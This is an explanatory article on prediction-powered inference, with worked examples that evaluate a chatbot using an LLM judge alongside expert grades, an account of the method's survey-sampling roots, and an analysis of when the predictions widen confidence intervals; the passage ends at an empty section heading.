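# Prediction-powered inference: using model predictions to tighten confidence intervals, and when they widen them

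## The problem: few gold-standard labels and many model-generated ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating a quantity, such as a disease rate or the accuracy of an AI system, from two sets of data. The small set contains measurements that researchers trust, usually judgements by human experts. The large set contains only a model's predictions of such measurements. The method uses the small set to estimate how far off the predictions are on average, and corrects the large set by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and tried it on data from proteomics, astronomy, genomics, remote sensing, the census and ecology.

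People who evaluate language models face the same shortage of trusted measurements. The gold-standard label is an expert's grade of an answer, which is slow and expensive to get. A second language model, the judge, can grade the same answer almost for free, and its grade serves as the prediction. Suppose a chatbot has answered 10,200 questions. Experts grade a random 200 of the answers, and the judge grades all 10,200. The labelled set has n = 200 answers with both grades, and the unlabelled set has N = 10,000 answers with only the judge's grade. Suppose also that the chatbot's true accuracy is 70%, which nobody in the study knows.

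### What 200 expert grades can establish

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to learn, here the chatbot's accuracy. If Y is 1 for an answer the expert accepts and 0 for one the expert rejects, accuracy is the mean of Y. As Mozer (2026) explains in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, survey statisticians would treat the 10,200 questions as the entire population, whereas researchers in prediction-powered inference treat them as draws from a larger supply of similar questions. An evaluator who cares about next month's users wants the mean over the larger supply. Because there are so few labels, the choice changes the standard error below by only about 1%.

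The obvious estimate is the sample mean, the share of the 200 answers that the experts accept. Suppose they accept 140, so the sample mean is 70%. Another random 200 might have given 67% or 74%. How much the estimate varies between samples depends on the variance of Y, the average squared distance of a label from the mean. Here 70% of the labels are 1, which is 0.3 above the mean, and 30% are 0, which is 0.7 below it, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a standard error of √(0.21/200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, which is the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean.

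A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, because a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Here it runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. This is the classical interval, which uses only the gold-standard labels. The 95% describes the procedure rather than this particular interval. If the experts repeatedly graded new random samples of 200, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. That share is called the coverage, and an interval is valid if its coverage is at least the stated level.

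The classical interval passes that test, but it is too wide for an evaluator to tell a chatbot that scores 70% from one that scores 75%. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the interval's width would take 800 expert grades, and narrowing it to two points on either side would take about 2,000.

### What happens when the judge's grades stand in for the truth

The judge's 10,000 further grades are not used. Suppose the experts' and the judge's grades compare as follows on the 200 answers that both have graded, and that the same proportions hold among all the questions.

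| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Expert rejects | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 168 answers, or 84%. The covariance is more useful for what follows. It measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their means together. For grades of 0 and 1, it equals the share of answers that both accept minus the product of the two acceptance rates, which here is 0.66 − 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.114. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (0.458 for the experts' grades and 0.414 for the judge's) gives the correlation, ρ ≈ 0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge that graded by tossing a coin would have a correlation of zero. Adding a constant to every prediction changes their mean but doesn't change their correlation with the truth, so predictions can be highly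 correlated with the truth even if they are all too high.

This judge is too generous. It passes 78% of answers, and an evaluator who took its grades as true would report 78% with a standard error of √(0.1716/10,000) ≈ 0.4 points. The interval would run from 77.2% to 78.8%, about an eighth of the width of the experts' interval, and miss the truth by a wide margin. More judging makes matters worse:

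| Answers judged | 95% interval from the judge's grades alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.9% to 86.1% |
| 1,000 | 75.4% to 80.6% |
| 10,000 | 77.2% to 78.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 77.9% to 78.1% |

The error of the judge-only estimate has two parts. One is the gap between the judge's pass rate in the sample and its pass rate over all questions, which shrinks as the sample grows. The other is the gap between the judge's 78% pass rate over all questions and the true accuracy of 70%, which stays the same however many answers are judged. With 100 judged answers, the confidence interval contains the true accuracy about half the time; with 1,000, it almost never does. Even with unlimited grades from this judge, the estimate would be off by 8 points, which is the standard error that 33 expert grades would give. Pooling the two kinds of grade doesn't help either, because 140 expert acceptances and 7,800 judge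 passes out of 10,200 grades give 77.8%.

The judge's average is 8 points too high because it wrongly passes 12% of all answers and wrongly fails only 4%. A higher rate of agreement with the experts would not necessarily reduce this error. A judge that agreed with them 92% of the time but wrongly passed the other 8% of answers would also be 8 points too high. If the errors were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, the average would be right even at the current 84% agreement.

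The same failure occurs in more complicated analyses. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2023) examines regressions that use a predicted outcome in place of the real one. For example, an evaluator might use a judge's grades to test whether longer questions get worse answers. As the sample grows, the estimated slope converges to a value whose formula does not include the real outcome Y. It describes how the judge's grades vary with question length, which may differ from how correctness varies with length. In simulations, as the samples grew sixteenfold, false positives became more common and confidence intervals missed the true value more often, for the same reason as in the table above. A correction that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020 failed in the same way unless the prediction model matched the true regression function. The 2023 prediction-powered method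 kept its coverage with every prediction model Motwani and Witten tried.

Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, sort the failures into bias and understated variance. In their simplest demonstration, the outcome is the sum of ten independent predictors plus noise, and the aim is to estimate the slope on one of them, which is 1. A random forest (a standard machine-learning model) trained on only the other nine predictors can account for up to nine elevenths of the outcome's variance, yet regressing its predictions on the missing predictor gives a slope near zero. A forest trained on the predictor of interest and one other gets the slope about right, but its predictions leave out most of the outcome's scatter, so by their formulas the standard error is at most a third of what it should be. They say predictive accuracy can be high in all the cases they try.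 That is hard to believe for a forest with two of the ten predictors, so the nine-predictor case is the better evidence that accurate predictions can still lead to wrong inferences.

Salerno and colleagues' real-data example uses Florida voter records, which contain each voter's own statement of race. They guessed race from surnames instead and computed turnout in the 2008 election for each guessed group. For voters in the "Other" category, the guesses were 96% accurate, but the turnout estimate was still off by 1.71 points. The 96% somewhat overstates how good those guesses were, since a classifier can score that high on a small group by hardly ever assigning anyone to it, and by another measure the guesses were barely better than chance. Two other groups give a cleaner comparison. Guesses for Hispanic voters were 94% accurate and good by both measures, and turnout was off by 0.54 points.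 Guesses for Black voters were only 88% accurate, yet turnout was off by just 0.10 points.

Individual prediction errors sometimes average out, as with the judge whose errors split evenly, but checking whether they have requires at least some gold-standard labels. *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues, 2024) warns that estimates from such shortcuts are biased and often very precise, so researchers grow more confident in wrong answers.

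### Where the method comes from

Since the 1930s, statisticians have combined a cheap measurement on many units with a costly one on a few. Jerzy Neyman introduced this design, now called two-phase or double sampling, to estimate a population mean at lower cost, as *Weighted likelihood estimation under two-phase sampling* (2011) describes. Three later lines of work led to the estimator that prediction-powered inference uses for a mean. This estimator is the average prediction minus the average prediction error on the labelled set (in the example, 78% − 8% = 70%).

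One line of work on this problem comes from survey sampling. A statistical office may hold administrative records on every household but have interviewed only a few. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described the difference estimator for this situation in 1976. The office predicts the outcome for every household from the records, averages the predictions, and adds the average of outcome minus prediction among the interviewed households. The generalized regression estimator, or GREG, multiplies the contribution of the records by a regression coefficient, so records that are only weakly related to the outcome have little effect on the estimate.

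Simulation researchers reached the same formula through a method called control variates. Gronsbell and colleagues retell an example in which a statistician uses simulation to estimate how often a new test detects an effect. The statistician also runs an older test, whose detection rate is already known from theory, on the same simulated datasets. If the older test detects the effect more often than it should, the simulated datasets happened to be easy ones, and the statistician lowers the estimate for the new test in proportion. The judge's verdicts can be used in the same way as the older test's results. If the judge had passed 82% of the 200 labelled answers and 78% of the rest, the experts would probably have drawn an easy batch, and their 70% should be corrected downward. The best size for that correction depends on the covariance, and estimating the covariance from the same small sample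 makes the result less precise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Lavenberg and Welch had worked out how much less precise for normally distributed data by 1981.

The remaining line of work treats the 10,000 absent expert grades as missing data. Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW), which Robins and colleagues developed in the 1990s, starts from a prediction for every item and then adds the prediction error of each labelled item, weighted by the inverse of that item's chance of being labelled. In the example the chance is 200 in 10,200, so each expert-graded answer has a weight of 51 and represents 51 answers. Summing the 200 weighted errors and dividing by 10,200 gives their plain average, so AIPW reduces to the difference estimator here. When labelling is random, a bad prediction model makes this kind of estimator less precise but does not bias it. *Calibeating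 Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) restates this property for the whole AIPW family. Lumley and Dai had already related survey estimators to AIPW well before 2023, in *Survey calibration and two-phase designs* (2007).

For estimating a mean, the 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues added very little. They acknowledge this in their review of related work, where they identify their mean estimator as the difference estimator and cite both GREG and AIPW. Their contribution is a general method for any estimand that minimises an average convex loss, including medians, other quantiles, and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. The method assumes nothing about the model that supplies the predictions, except that it was not trained on the data at hand. They also give versions that do not rely on large-sample approximations, and others for certain cases in which the labelled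 and unlabelled items differ in kind. The lack of assumptions about the model suits present practice because, as Salerno and colleagues observe, users of a commercial language model typically cannot see its training data or architecture. Classical survey statisticians, by contrast, chose the prediction model and could inspect it.

Mozer, the most direct of the critics, compares the formulas and shows that the original method is the difference estimator and that PPI++, a 2023 refinement that adjusts how much the predictions count, is GREG. She argues that the guarantee of valid inference, however poor the predictions, is the defining property of a family of estimators that survey statisticians have studied for fifty years. Her algebra is indisputable, but her complaint that the newer literature does not fully acknowledge this earlier work seems to apply more to the follow-up work than to the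 2023 paper, which named the difference estimator. She credits the newer work with its wider range of estimands, its treatment of models trained on the labelled data, and its software. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) largely agree with her about what is new, since survey methods have mostly dealt with means and totals.

The neglect of older work seems to have had practical consequences for regression. Gronsbell and colleagues took an estimator that Chen and Chen had published in 2000 for two-phase samples and applied it to machine-learning predictions. They found that in large samples it is never less precise than using the gold-standard labels alone, whereas the original prediction-powered estimator, published in 2023, can be less precise.

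## Computing a prediction-powered interval

With f for an item's prediction and Y for its gold-standard label, the prediction-powered estimate of a mean is:

estimate = average of f over the N unlabelled items + average of (Y − f) over the n labelled items

The second average corrects the bias of the first. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the rectifier. They define it as f − Y and subtract it, which gives the same estimate. Their original method gives the predictions full weight, so its interval is the untuned interval. PPI++ later allowed other weights.

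### Why the estimate is unbiased, and how much it varies

An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. With E standing for an average over the whole population, two lines are enough to show this for any predictor:

E[average of f, unlabelled set] = E[f]

E[average of (Y − f), labelled set] = E[Y] − E[f]

The sum is E[Y], because E[f] cancels. This holds however accurate f is, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the judge graded by tossing a coin. It does require that both sets are random samples from the same population, so that E[f] is the same in both lines, and that the judge has not learned from the labelled answers.

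The variance is almost as easy to derive. The two averages use different items, so they are independent and their variances add:

Var(estimate) = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

The first term usually dominates because n is small. It depends on Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f), which measures how much the prediction error varies from one item to the next. The average error doesn't affect this variance. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has errors with zero variance, and the rectifier removes them completely.

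A 95% interval then takes five steps:

1. Average the predictions on the unlabelled set and compute their variance.
2. For each item in the labelled set, subtract the prediction from the gold-standard label. Average these differences and compute their variance.
3. Add the two averages to get the estimate.
4. Divide the variance of the differences by n and the variance of the predictions by N. Add the results and take the square root to get the standard error.
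5. Extend the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

### The chatbot example with a good judge

Suppose a better judge grades the same chatbot, whose true accuracy is 70%. This judge passes 90% of the answers that the experts accept and fails 80% of those they reject. On the 200 labelled answers, the judge's grades and the experts' grades compare as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
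|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Expert rejects | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

Suppose the judge also passes 6,900 of the 10,000 unlabelled answers, or 69%. On the labelled set, Y − f is 1 for the 14 answers that the judge wrongly fails, −1 for the 12 that it wrongly passes, and 0 for the rest. The average difference is 2/200, or 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 69% + 1% = 70%.

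The standard error depends on Var(f) = 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139 and the covariance of Y and f, which is 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.147. So Var(Y − f) = 0.21 + 0.2139 − 2 × 0.147 = 0.1299, compared with 0.21 for the expert grades. The standard error is √(0.1299/200 + 0.2139/10,000) ≈ 0.0259, and the interval extends 5.1 points to either side, from 64.9% to 75.1%. The classical interval extends 6.4 points to either side. The evaluator would need about 313 expert grades to match the narrower interval without using predictions.

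Because the labelled set accounts for 97% of the variance, even an unlimited supply of judged answers would only reduce the half-width from 5.1 points to 5.0.

The generous judge from the earlier example, which passed 78% of answers, gives an interval nearly as narrow. Its differences average −8 points and have a variance of 0.1536, so the estimate is again 70% and the half-width is 5.5 points, only 0.4 points more than with the better judge. The correction removes the judge's average error of 8 points. Error that varies unpredictably between answers still widens the interval, and with enough of it the interval becomes wider than the classical one.

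Rearranging the formula gives the control-variates form, which takes the experts' 70%, adds the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled set, and subtracts its pass rate on the labelled set. At full weight, the estimate always moves by the whole gap between the two pass rates, even when a smaller adjustment would be more precise.

Some versions of the method average the predictions over all 10,200 answers instead of the 10,000 unlabelled ones. Song and colleagues note that this makes a negligible difference when the labelled set is a small random sample. The labelled answers contribute to both averages, and the variance becomes Var(Y − f)/n + (Var(Y) − Var(Y − f))/N, where N is the size of the whole pool. Mozer's approximation replaces Var(Y) with Var(f), which is almost equal to it for this judge. The half-width is 5.0 points either way. If the evaluator cares only about these 10,200 questions,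 the judge's average over them is known exactly, and the half-width falls to 4.9 points.

### The recipe for other estimands

The original method handles medians, regression coefficients and other estimands by turning each one into a question about a mean.

The mean of Y is the value θ that minimises the average of the loss ½(Y − θ)². This loss is convex (its graph against θ is bowl-shaped), so the average loss is lowest where its slope is zero. The slope for a single item is θ − Y, so the average slope is zero exactly when θ is the mean of Y. We can therefore test whether a candidate θ is the true mean by testing whether the average slope is zero. The same holds for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, each with its own loss. With several coefficients, the slopes for each coefficient together form the gradient. Losses with a kink, such as the one for the median, have a subgradient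 instead, which serves the same purpose.

Write g(θ; X, Y) for the gradient at θ for an item with features X and gold-standard label Y. The recipe is:

1. Choose a convex loss that the estimand minimises on average, and work out its gradient.
2. For a candidate θ, average g(θ; X, f) over the unlabelled set. This is the gradient according to the predictions.
3. On the labelled set, average g(θ; X, Y) − g(θ; X, f). This estimates the rectifier, the error that the predictions cause in the gradient.
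4. Add the two averages to get the corrected gradient, and compute its standard error as for any prediction-powered mean.
5. Keep θ if the corrected gradient lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero.
6. Repeat for every candidate. The values kept form the confidence set.

For a mean, θ cancels out of the rectifier, leaving the average of f − Y. The values of θ that are kept then form exactly the interval computed above.

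With a single parameter, the recipe needs no correction for the number of tests, even if it tests thousands of candidates, because the confidence set misses the true value only if the test at that value rejects it. This happens in about 5% of large samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a version that is valid for samples of any size. It builds separate intervals for the rectifier and the prediction-based gradient, and splits the 5% error allowance between them. Their algorithms for this version require known bounds on the data. They also extend the method to losses that are not convex, such as one for the most common value, by correcting the loss itself instead of its gradient. They expect this extension to be less powerful than the convex recipe where both apply.

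The rectifier's sign should come from the steps, not from the published summary tables, because some rows of those tables reverse it and the wrong sign doubles the bias that the correction should remove. The table by Angelopoulos and colleagues in *Science* has the wrong sign for a general convex loss, and the preprint also has it wrong for the median and other quantiles.

### A median, worked through

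Suppose the experts and the judge rate each answer on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, and the evaluator wants the median expert rating. The loss is half the distance between the expert rating Y and a candidate median θ. Its slope is +½ for an answer rated at or below θ and −½ for one rated above, so the average slope is the share of answers rated at or below θ, minus one half. The candidate is the median if that share is 50%. Other quantiles have different target shares, such as 25% for the lower quartile.

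The rectifier at θ is the share of labelled answers that the experts rate at or below θ, minus the share that the judge does. Take θ = 70, and suppose the judge rates 40% of the unlabelled answers at or below 70. On the labelled set, the experts rate 26 answers at or below 70 that the judge rates above it, and the reverse happens for 6 answers. The rectifier is (26 − 6)/200, or 10 points, and the corrected share is 50%. The variance of the differences is 32/200 − 0.10² = 0.15, so the standard error is √(0.15/200 + 0.24/10,000) ≈ 0.028 and the margin is 5.5 points. Since 50% is right on target, 70 stays in the set. Other candidates go through the same test, here with invented figures:

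| Candidate median | Judge's share at or below it | Rectifier | Corrected share | Margin | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30% | +9 points | 39% | 5.3 points | No |
| 67 | 35% | +10 points | 45% | 5.4 points | Yes |
| 70 | 40% | +10 points | 50% | 5.5 points | Yes |
| 73 | 45% | +10 points | 55% | 5.5 points | Yes |
| 76 | 52% | +9 points | 61% | 5.3 points | No |

If the shares rise evenly between these rows, a finer search would put the ends of the interval near 66.8 and 73.2. The expert ratings alone would give an interval of roughly 66 to 74. The median of the judge's ratings is about 75, which is outside both intervals because this judge rates answers too highly.

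The rectifier for a median, unlike the one for a mean, changes with the candidate value, because a judge may be accurate about poor answers and unreliable about good ones. The candidates must also cover every plausible value. The published algorithm searches only between the smallest and largest predictions, so it could not find a true median of 70 if the judge never gave a rating below 80.

### Regression coefficients

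For linear regression, the analyst can compute the estimate directly, without a search. The analyst regresses the predictions on the features in the unlabelled set, regresses the prediction errors f − Y on the same features in the labelled set, and subtracts the second set of coefficients (the rectifiers) from the first. The variances come from the standard robust formulas for regression, which do not assume that the true relationship is linear.

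Suppose the judge's pass rate falls by 1 point for every extra 100 words in the question, but the judge is also more lenient on long questions, so that f − Y rises by 2 points per 100 words. Correctness then falls by 1 + 2 = 3 points per 100 words, three times as fast as the judge's pass rate. A judge that was equally lenient at every length would shift only the intercept. Because a judge can be right on average and still get a slope badly wrong, an evaluator who studies slopes should check whether the judge's errors vary with the feature in question.

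Logistic regression, the usual choice when Y is 0 or 1, has the gradient X(μ − Y) for each item, where μ is the probability that Y = 1 under the candidate coefficients. Using f in place of Y gives X(μ − f). Subtracting this from the original gradient leaves X(f − Y), and the rectifier is the average of that difference. The rectifier does not depend on the candidate coefficients, so the analyst computes it only once. The rest of the gradient does depend on them, and no formula gives the confidence set directly.

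### The grid search and its replacements

When there is no such formula, the original method lays a grid over the possible values and tests each point. This is quick for one median but soon becomes impractical for several coefficients, because the grid must contain every combination of values. With 100 values per coefficient, two coefficients require 10,000 tests, three require a million, and ten require 10²⁰.

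*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes the grid version of logistic regression as essentially impossible to implement beyond two or three coefficients. In the paper's simulations, the grid version was slower than the PPI++ method and gave wider intervals, partly because a valid grid has to include an extra point along each dimension. It often returned infinite intervals because the program stopped refining the grid after a set number of attempts. The original test also covers all the coefficients jointly, even if the analyst cares about only one. With ten coefficients, this raises the test's threshold to about 2.81 standard errors, from 1.96 for a single coefficient. Means, single quantiles and linear regression don't need a grid. For most other convex problems, PPI++ finds the coefficients that minimise a corrected loss and computes confidence intervals around them.

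*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) describes a method that needs neither the grid nor a separate derivation for each estimand. The analyst repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, from the labelled and unlabelled sets. For each draw, the analyst applies an ordinary estimator to the predictions on the unlabelled set, adds the same estimator's result on the gold-standard labels, and subtracts its result on the predictions for the labelled set. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. The method works for estimands that the earlier theory does not easily handle, such as the correlation between age and income.

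Zrnic tested the bootstrap at the 90% level on most of the 2023 paper's datasets, splitting each one at random 100 times. For the median in the gene-expression data, the bootstrap improved on the original prediction-powered intervals about as much as those had improved on the classical ones. The two prediction-powered methods gave similar widths on the galaxy and census data, and the bootstrap was slightly worse on the protein data. Its coverage fell slightly below 90% for the coefficient relating income to health insurance. Zrnic suggests that more bootstrap draws might fix this. For an analyst with an unusual estimand, the bootstrap's simplicity probably outweighs these small differences.

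### What the 2023 experiments found

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on datasets in which every item already had a gold-standard label. In each of 100 trials, they picked n items at random as the labelled set and hid the labels of the rest. They then compared the prediction-powered interval with the classical interval and with one that treated the predictions as true. They used the value computed from all the labels as the true value.

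In every application, the interval computed by treating predictions as true did not contain the right answer. The prediction-powered interval kept its coverage and was narrower than the classical one. To express the gain as a number of labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose a hypothesis for each application and counted the labels each method needed to reject it at the 95% level with high probability. They call such a rejection a discovery.

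| Application | Hypothesis to reject | Labels, prediction-powered | Labels, classical | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure (AlphaFold) | Odds ratio is at most 1 | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Galaxies | At most 20% are spiral | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Gene expression | Median is at most 5 | 764 | 900 | 15% |
| Deforestation | There is none | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Health insurance | Coefficient on income is at most 0.000015 | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
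| Income | Coefficient on age is at most $800 a year | 177 | 282 | 37% |

The number of labels needed to reject a false hypothesis rises sharply as the hypothesis gets closer to the truth. The ratio of labels needed with predictions to labels needed without them is more informative. When the unlabelled set is very large, this ratio is roughly Var(Y − f)/Var(Y) for a mean, whatever the hypothesis. In the chatbot example, 126 expert grades with the good judge would be as precise as 200 without it, a reduction of about 37%.

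The largest saving came in a study of proteins. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence, and biologists had used its predictions to ask whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in disordered regions, the stretches that have no fixed shape. The data covered 10,803 positions, and the modification in the main test was phosphorylation. Angelopoulos and colleagues computed one prediction-powered interval for the share of modified positions that are disordered and another for the unmodified positions, each at the 97.5% level, and combined them into an interval for the odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means that modified positions are more likely to be disordered than unmodified ones. Classical intervals were often so wide that they included 1, so they did not establish even the direction of the association. Using the predictions alone greatly overestimated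 the odds ratio.

For galaxies, the estimand was the share with spiral arms, as judged by volunteers who labelled telescope images for the Galaxy Zoo 2 project. The predictions came from an image classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned on other images from the project. They report using 1,364,122 labelled images but also say that the project annotated roughly 300,000. These figures are hard to reconcile, but the discrepancy should hardly affect the result, since both are far larger than 189. The paper's software, *ppi_py*, includes this dataset as its first example. With 1,000 labels, it returns a 90% interval from 23.2% to 26.3%, and the share among all the labelled images is 25.9%. The interval is 3.0 points wide, compared with about 4.6 for a classical interval from the same number of labels.

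Savings were much smaller for gene expression and health insurance. The gene-expression data contained 61,150 yeast promoters, the stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. A transformer model predicted the activity each promoter would produce. The health insurance analysis used 2019 census records for 378,817 Californians to estimate how income relates to having private cover. Its predictions came from a gradient-boosted tree, a standard model for tabular data, trained on the previous year's records. A saving of 15% or 16% is worthwhile if the predictions already exist, but it would not justify much new modelling.

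In the income application, the researchers drew the unlabelled set with a weight of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so that it no longer resembled the labelled set. Because they knew these weights, they could reweight the labelled items to match, and the interval still contained the true coefficient. In practice, an analyst often doesn't know how the two sets differ.

The deforestation result is the least convincing of the six. If the hypothesis is that none of the Amazon was deforested, a single parcel with a gold-standard label of "deforested" disproves it. An interval based on the normal approximation excludes zero only after several such parcels, so the comparison between 21 and 35 labels mostly shows how many labels the approximation needs to reject a hypothesis that one parcel already disproves. The approximation is also least accurate with so few labels. The reduction in interval width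 across a range of sample sizes is better evidence that the satellite-based predictions helped.

The table also leaves out the labels used to build the predictors. To predict deforestation, the researchers trained a model on half of their 3,192 labelled parcels, and that model then saved 14 labels. The galaxy classifier and the census models were also trained on large sets of earlier labels, and the AlphaFold application used labelled protein positions to turn predicted structures into predictions of disorder. Only the gene-expression predictor needed almost none, because the researchers adjusted an existing model with five labels from each sample. The savings in the table therefore assume that a suitable predictor already exists. An evaluator who uses an off-the-shelf language model as a judge avoids most of the training, but may get predictions less well suited to the task.

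A seventh application counted plankton in images from an underwater instrument. The researchers had 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and 329,832 images from 2014 whose labels were withheld from the method. The share of plankton had changed between the two years. They used the 2013 images to estimate how often the classifier confused plankton with other matter, then used those error rates to correct the 2014 count. The resulting interval contained the true count, which the classifier's predictions alone missed.

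All seven applications had large unlabelled sets and predictors suited to the task. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran two further experiments, one with a weaker deforestation model and one with the unlabelled protein data cut to 1,000 positions. In both, the prediction-powered method needed more labels than the classical one.

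## Checking whether the predictions narrow or widen the interval

The untuned interval can be wider than the classical one because the predictions bring variance of their own into the estimate. For a mean, the classical estimate has variance Var(Y)/n, and the prediction-powered estimate has variance Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N. The untuned interval is therefore the narrower one when

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N < Var(Y)/n

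Angelopoulos and colleagues state the condition in this form. Multiplying by n, writing r for n/N and expanding Var(Y − f) gives

Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f) + r Var(f) < Var(Y)

Var(Y) cancels, and the rest rearranges to

Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) > (1 + r)/2

The left side is the slope from regressing the gold-standard labels on the predictions, or how much the label rises, on average, when the prediction rises by one unit. The right side depends only on the sizes of the two sets. With 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers, r is 0.02 and the slope must exceed 0.51 for the interval to narrow. The good judge has a slope of 0.147/0.2139 ≈ 0.69 and the generous judge 0.114/0.1716 ≈ 0.66, so both narrow the interval.

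The slope also equals the correlation ρ times the standard deviation of Y, divided by that of f. If the labels and predictions have equal variances and unlabelled items are plentiful, the condition is that ρ must exceed one half. The table shows results for values of ρ above and below this threshold. Its last column gives the effective sample size, which is the number of gold-standard labels that would give the same precision without predictions.

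| Correlation | Untuned width relative to classical | Effective sample size of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1,000 |

The interval can widen when the predictions are noisy or on the wrong scale, or when there are too few unlabelled items. A constant bias, like that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, does not affect the width.

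### Predictions that carry little information

Suppose the evaluator uses a poor judge. On the 200 labelled answers, it passes 84 of the 140 that the experts accept (60%) and 30 of the 60 that they reject (50%). Its overall pass rate is 57%, so Var(f) = 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.021, and the slope is only 0.09.

The variance of the differences is then 0.21 + 0.2451 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.4131, almost twice the variance of the expert grades. The standard error is √(0.4131/200 + 0.2451/10,000) ≈ 0.0457, so the interval extends 9.0 points to either side, compared with 6.4 for the classical interval. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is only about as precise as a classical estimate from 100 expert grades, even though it uses 200.

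The interval is wider because the untuned estimate moves by the whole gap between the judge's two pass rates. This judge's grades are almost unrelated to the experts', so the gap is mostly chance and adds noise to the estimate.

If Y and f have zero covariance, Var(Y − f) equals Var(Y) + Var(f). An uninformative predictor that is as variable as the labels therefore doubles the variance and widens the interval by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In this example, the grades of a judge that tosses a coin vary slightly more than the experts' grades, and the half-width is 9.5 points. A judge that passes every answer is equally uninformative, but its grades have no variance, so the interval is the same as the classical one.

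The harm from a bad predictor thus depends on how much its predictions vary. Lee and Kim (2026) illustrate this with simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*. In their first design, the outcome follows a rapidly oscillating curve plus noise, and the target is the mean outcome. They drew 500 items, labelled 50 of them at random, and repeated this 10,000 times. One predictor was a step function that gave one value above a cut-off and another below it. The curve rises and falls many times on each side of the cut-off, so the step function carries almost no information about the outcome. A second design used a gently sloping curve with local bumps and dips.

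| Method | Average length, first design | Coverage | Average length, second design | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2.30 | 94.7% | 0.88 | 94.2% |
| Step function | 2.43 | 94.6% | 1.03 | 95.1% |
| Main trend only | 1.48 | 94.2% | 0.88 | 94.5% |
| True curve | 0.90 | 94.8% | 0.59 | 94.8% |

The step function made the interval 6% longer in the first design and 16% longer in the second, while coverage stayed close to 95%. The step's variance is about 1.2 in both designs, but the outcome's variance is about 17 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the same useless predictor adds proportionally more variance in the second. A wrong model can also help. In the first design, a predictor that included the main sine wave but none of the ripples or bumps shortened the interval by more than a third.

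Predictions can also be informative but too noisy to narrow the interval. In one simulation in PPI++, Angelopoulos and colleagues made predictions by adding independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2, to labels with a standard deviation of 1. With unlimited unlabelled items, the formula gives an untuned interval that is a tenth as wide as the classical interval at the lowest noise level, equally wide at the middle level, and twice as wide at the highest. At the middle level, the correlation is 0.71, well above one half, but the predictions don't narrow the interval because their variance is twice that of the labels, which lowers the slope to exactly one half. The one-half rule for correlations is therefore safe only when the two variances are similar. A judge that changes its verdict when it grades the same answer twice adds this kind of noise, and averaging several verdicts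 per answer would reduce it.

### Predictions on the wrong scale

Suppose experts grade essays from 0 to 10 and a judge grades them from 0 to 100, always giving ten times the expert's grade. The correlation is perfect, but the slope is 0.1. Each difference Y − f is −9 times the expert's grade, so the untuned interval is at least nine times as wide as the classical one. Dividing the judge's grades by ten removes the problem.

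Most evaluators would notice a factor of ten, but a judge can exaggerate less obviously by giving very high grades to good essays and very low grades to mediocre ones. If its grades are more than twice as spread out as the experts', they widen the interval even when they are otherwise perfect. Grades that are too close together are safer. If the judge's grades are one-fifth as spread out as the experts' and otherwise perfect, the slope is 5 and the interval shrinks by about 20%. Rescaling the grades to match the experts' would shrink it far more.

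Calibrated probabilities already have the right scale. A judge is calibrated if the experts accept 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, and likewise for other values. Its slope is then exactly 1, so even a weak judge makes the untuned interval narrower than the classical one whenever N is larger than n, as long as its probabilities vary. A judge whose grades fall as the experts' grades rise has a negative slope and always widens the untuned interval. Choosing a weight other than 1 can correct both a wrong scale and a wrong sign.

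### Too few unlabelled items

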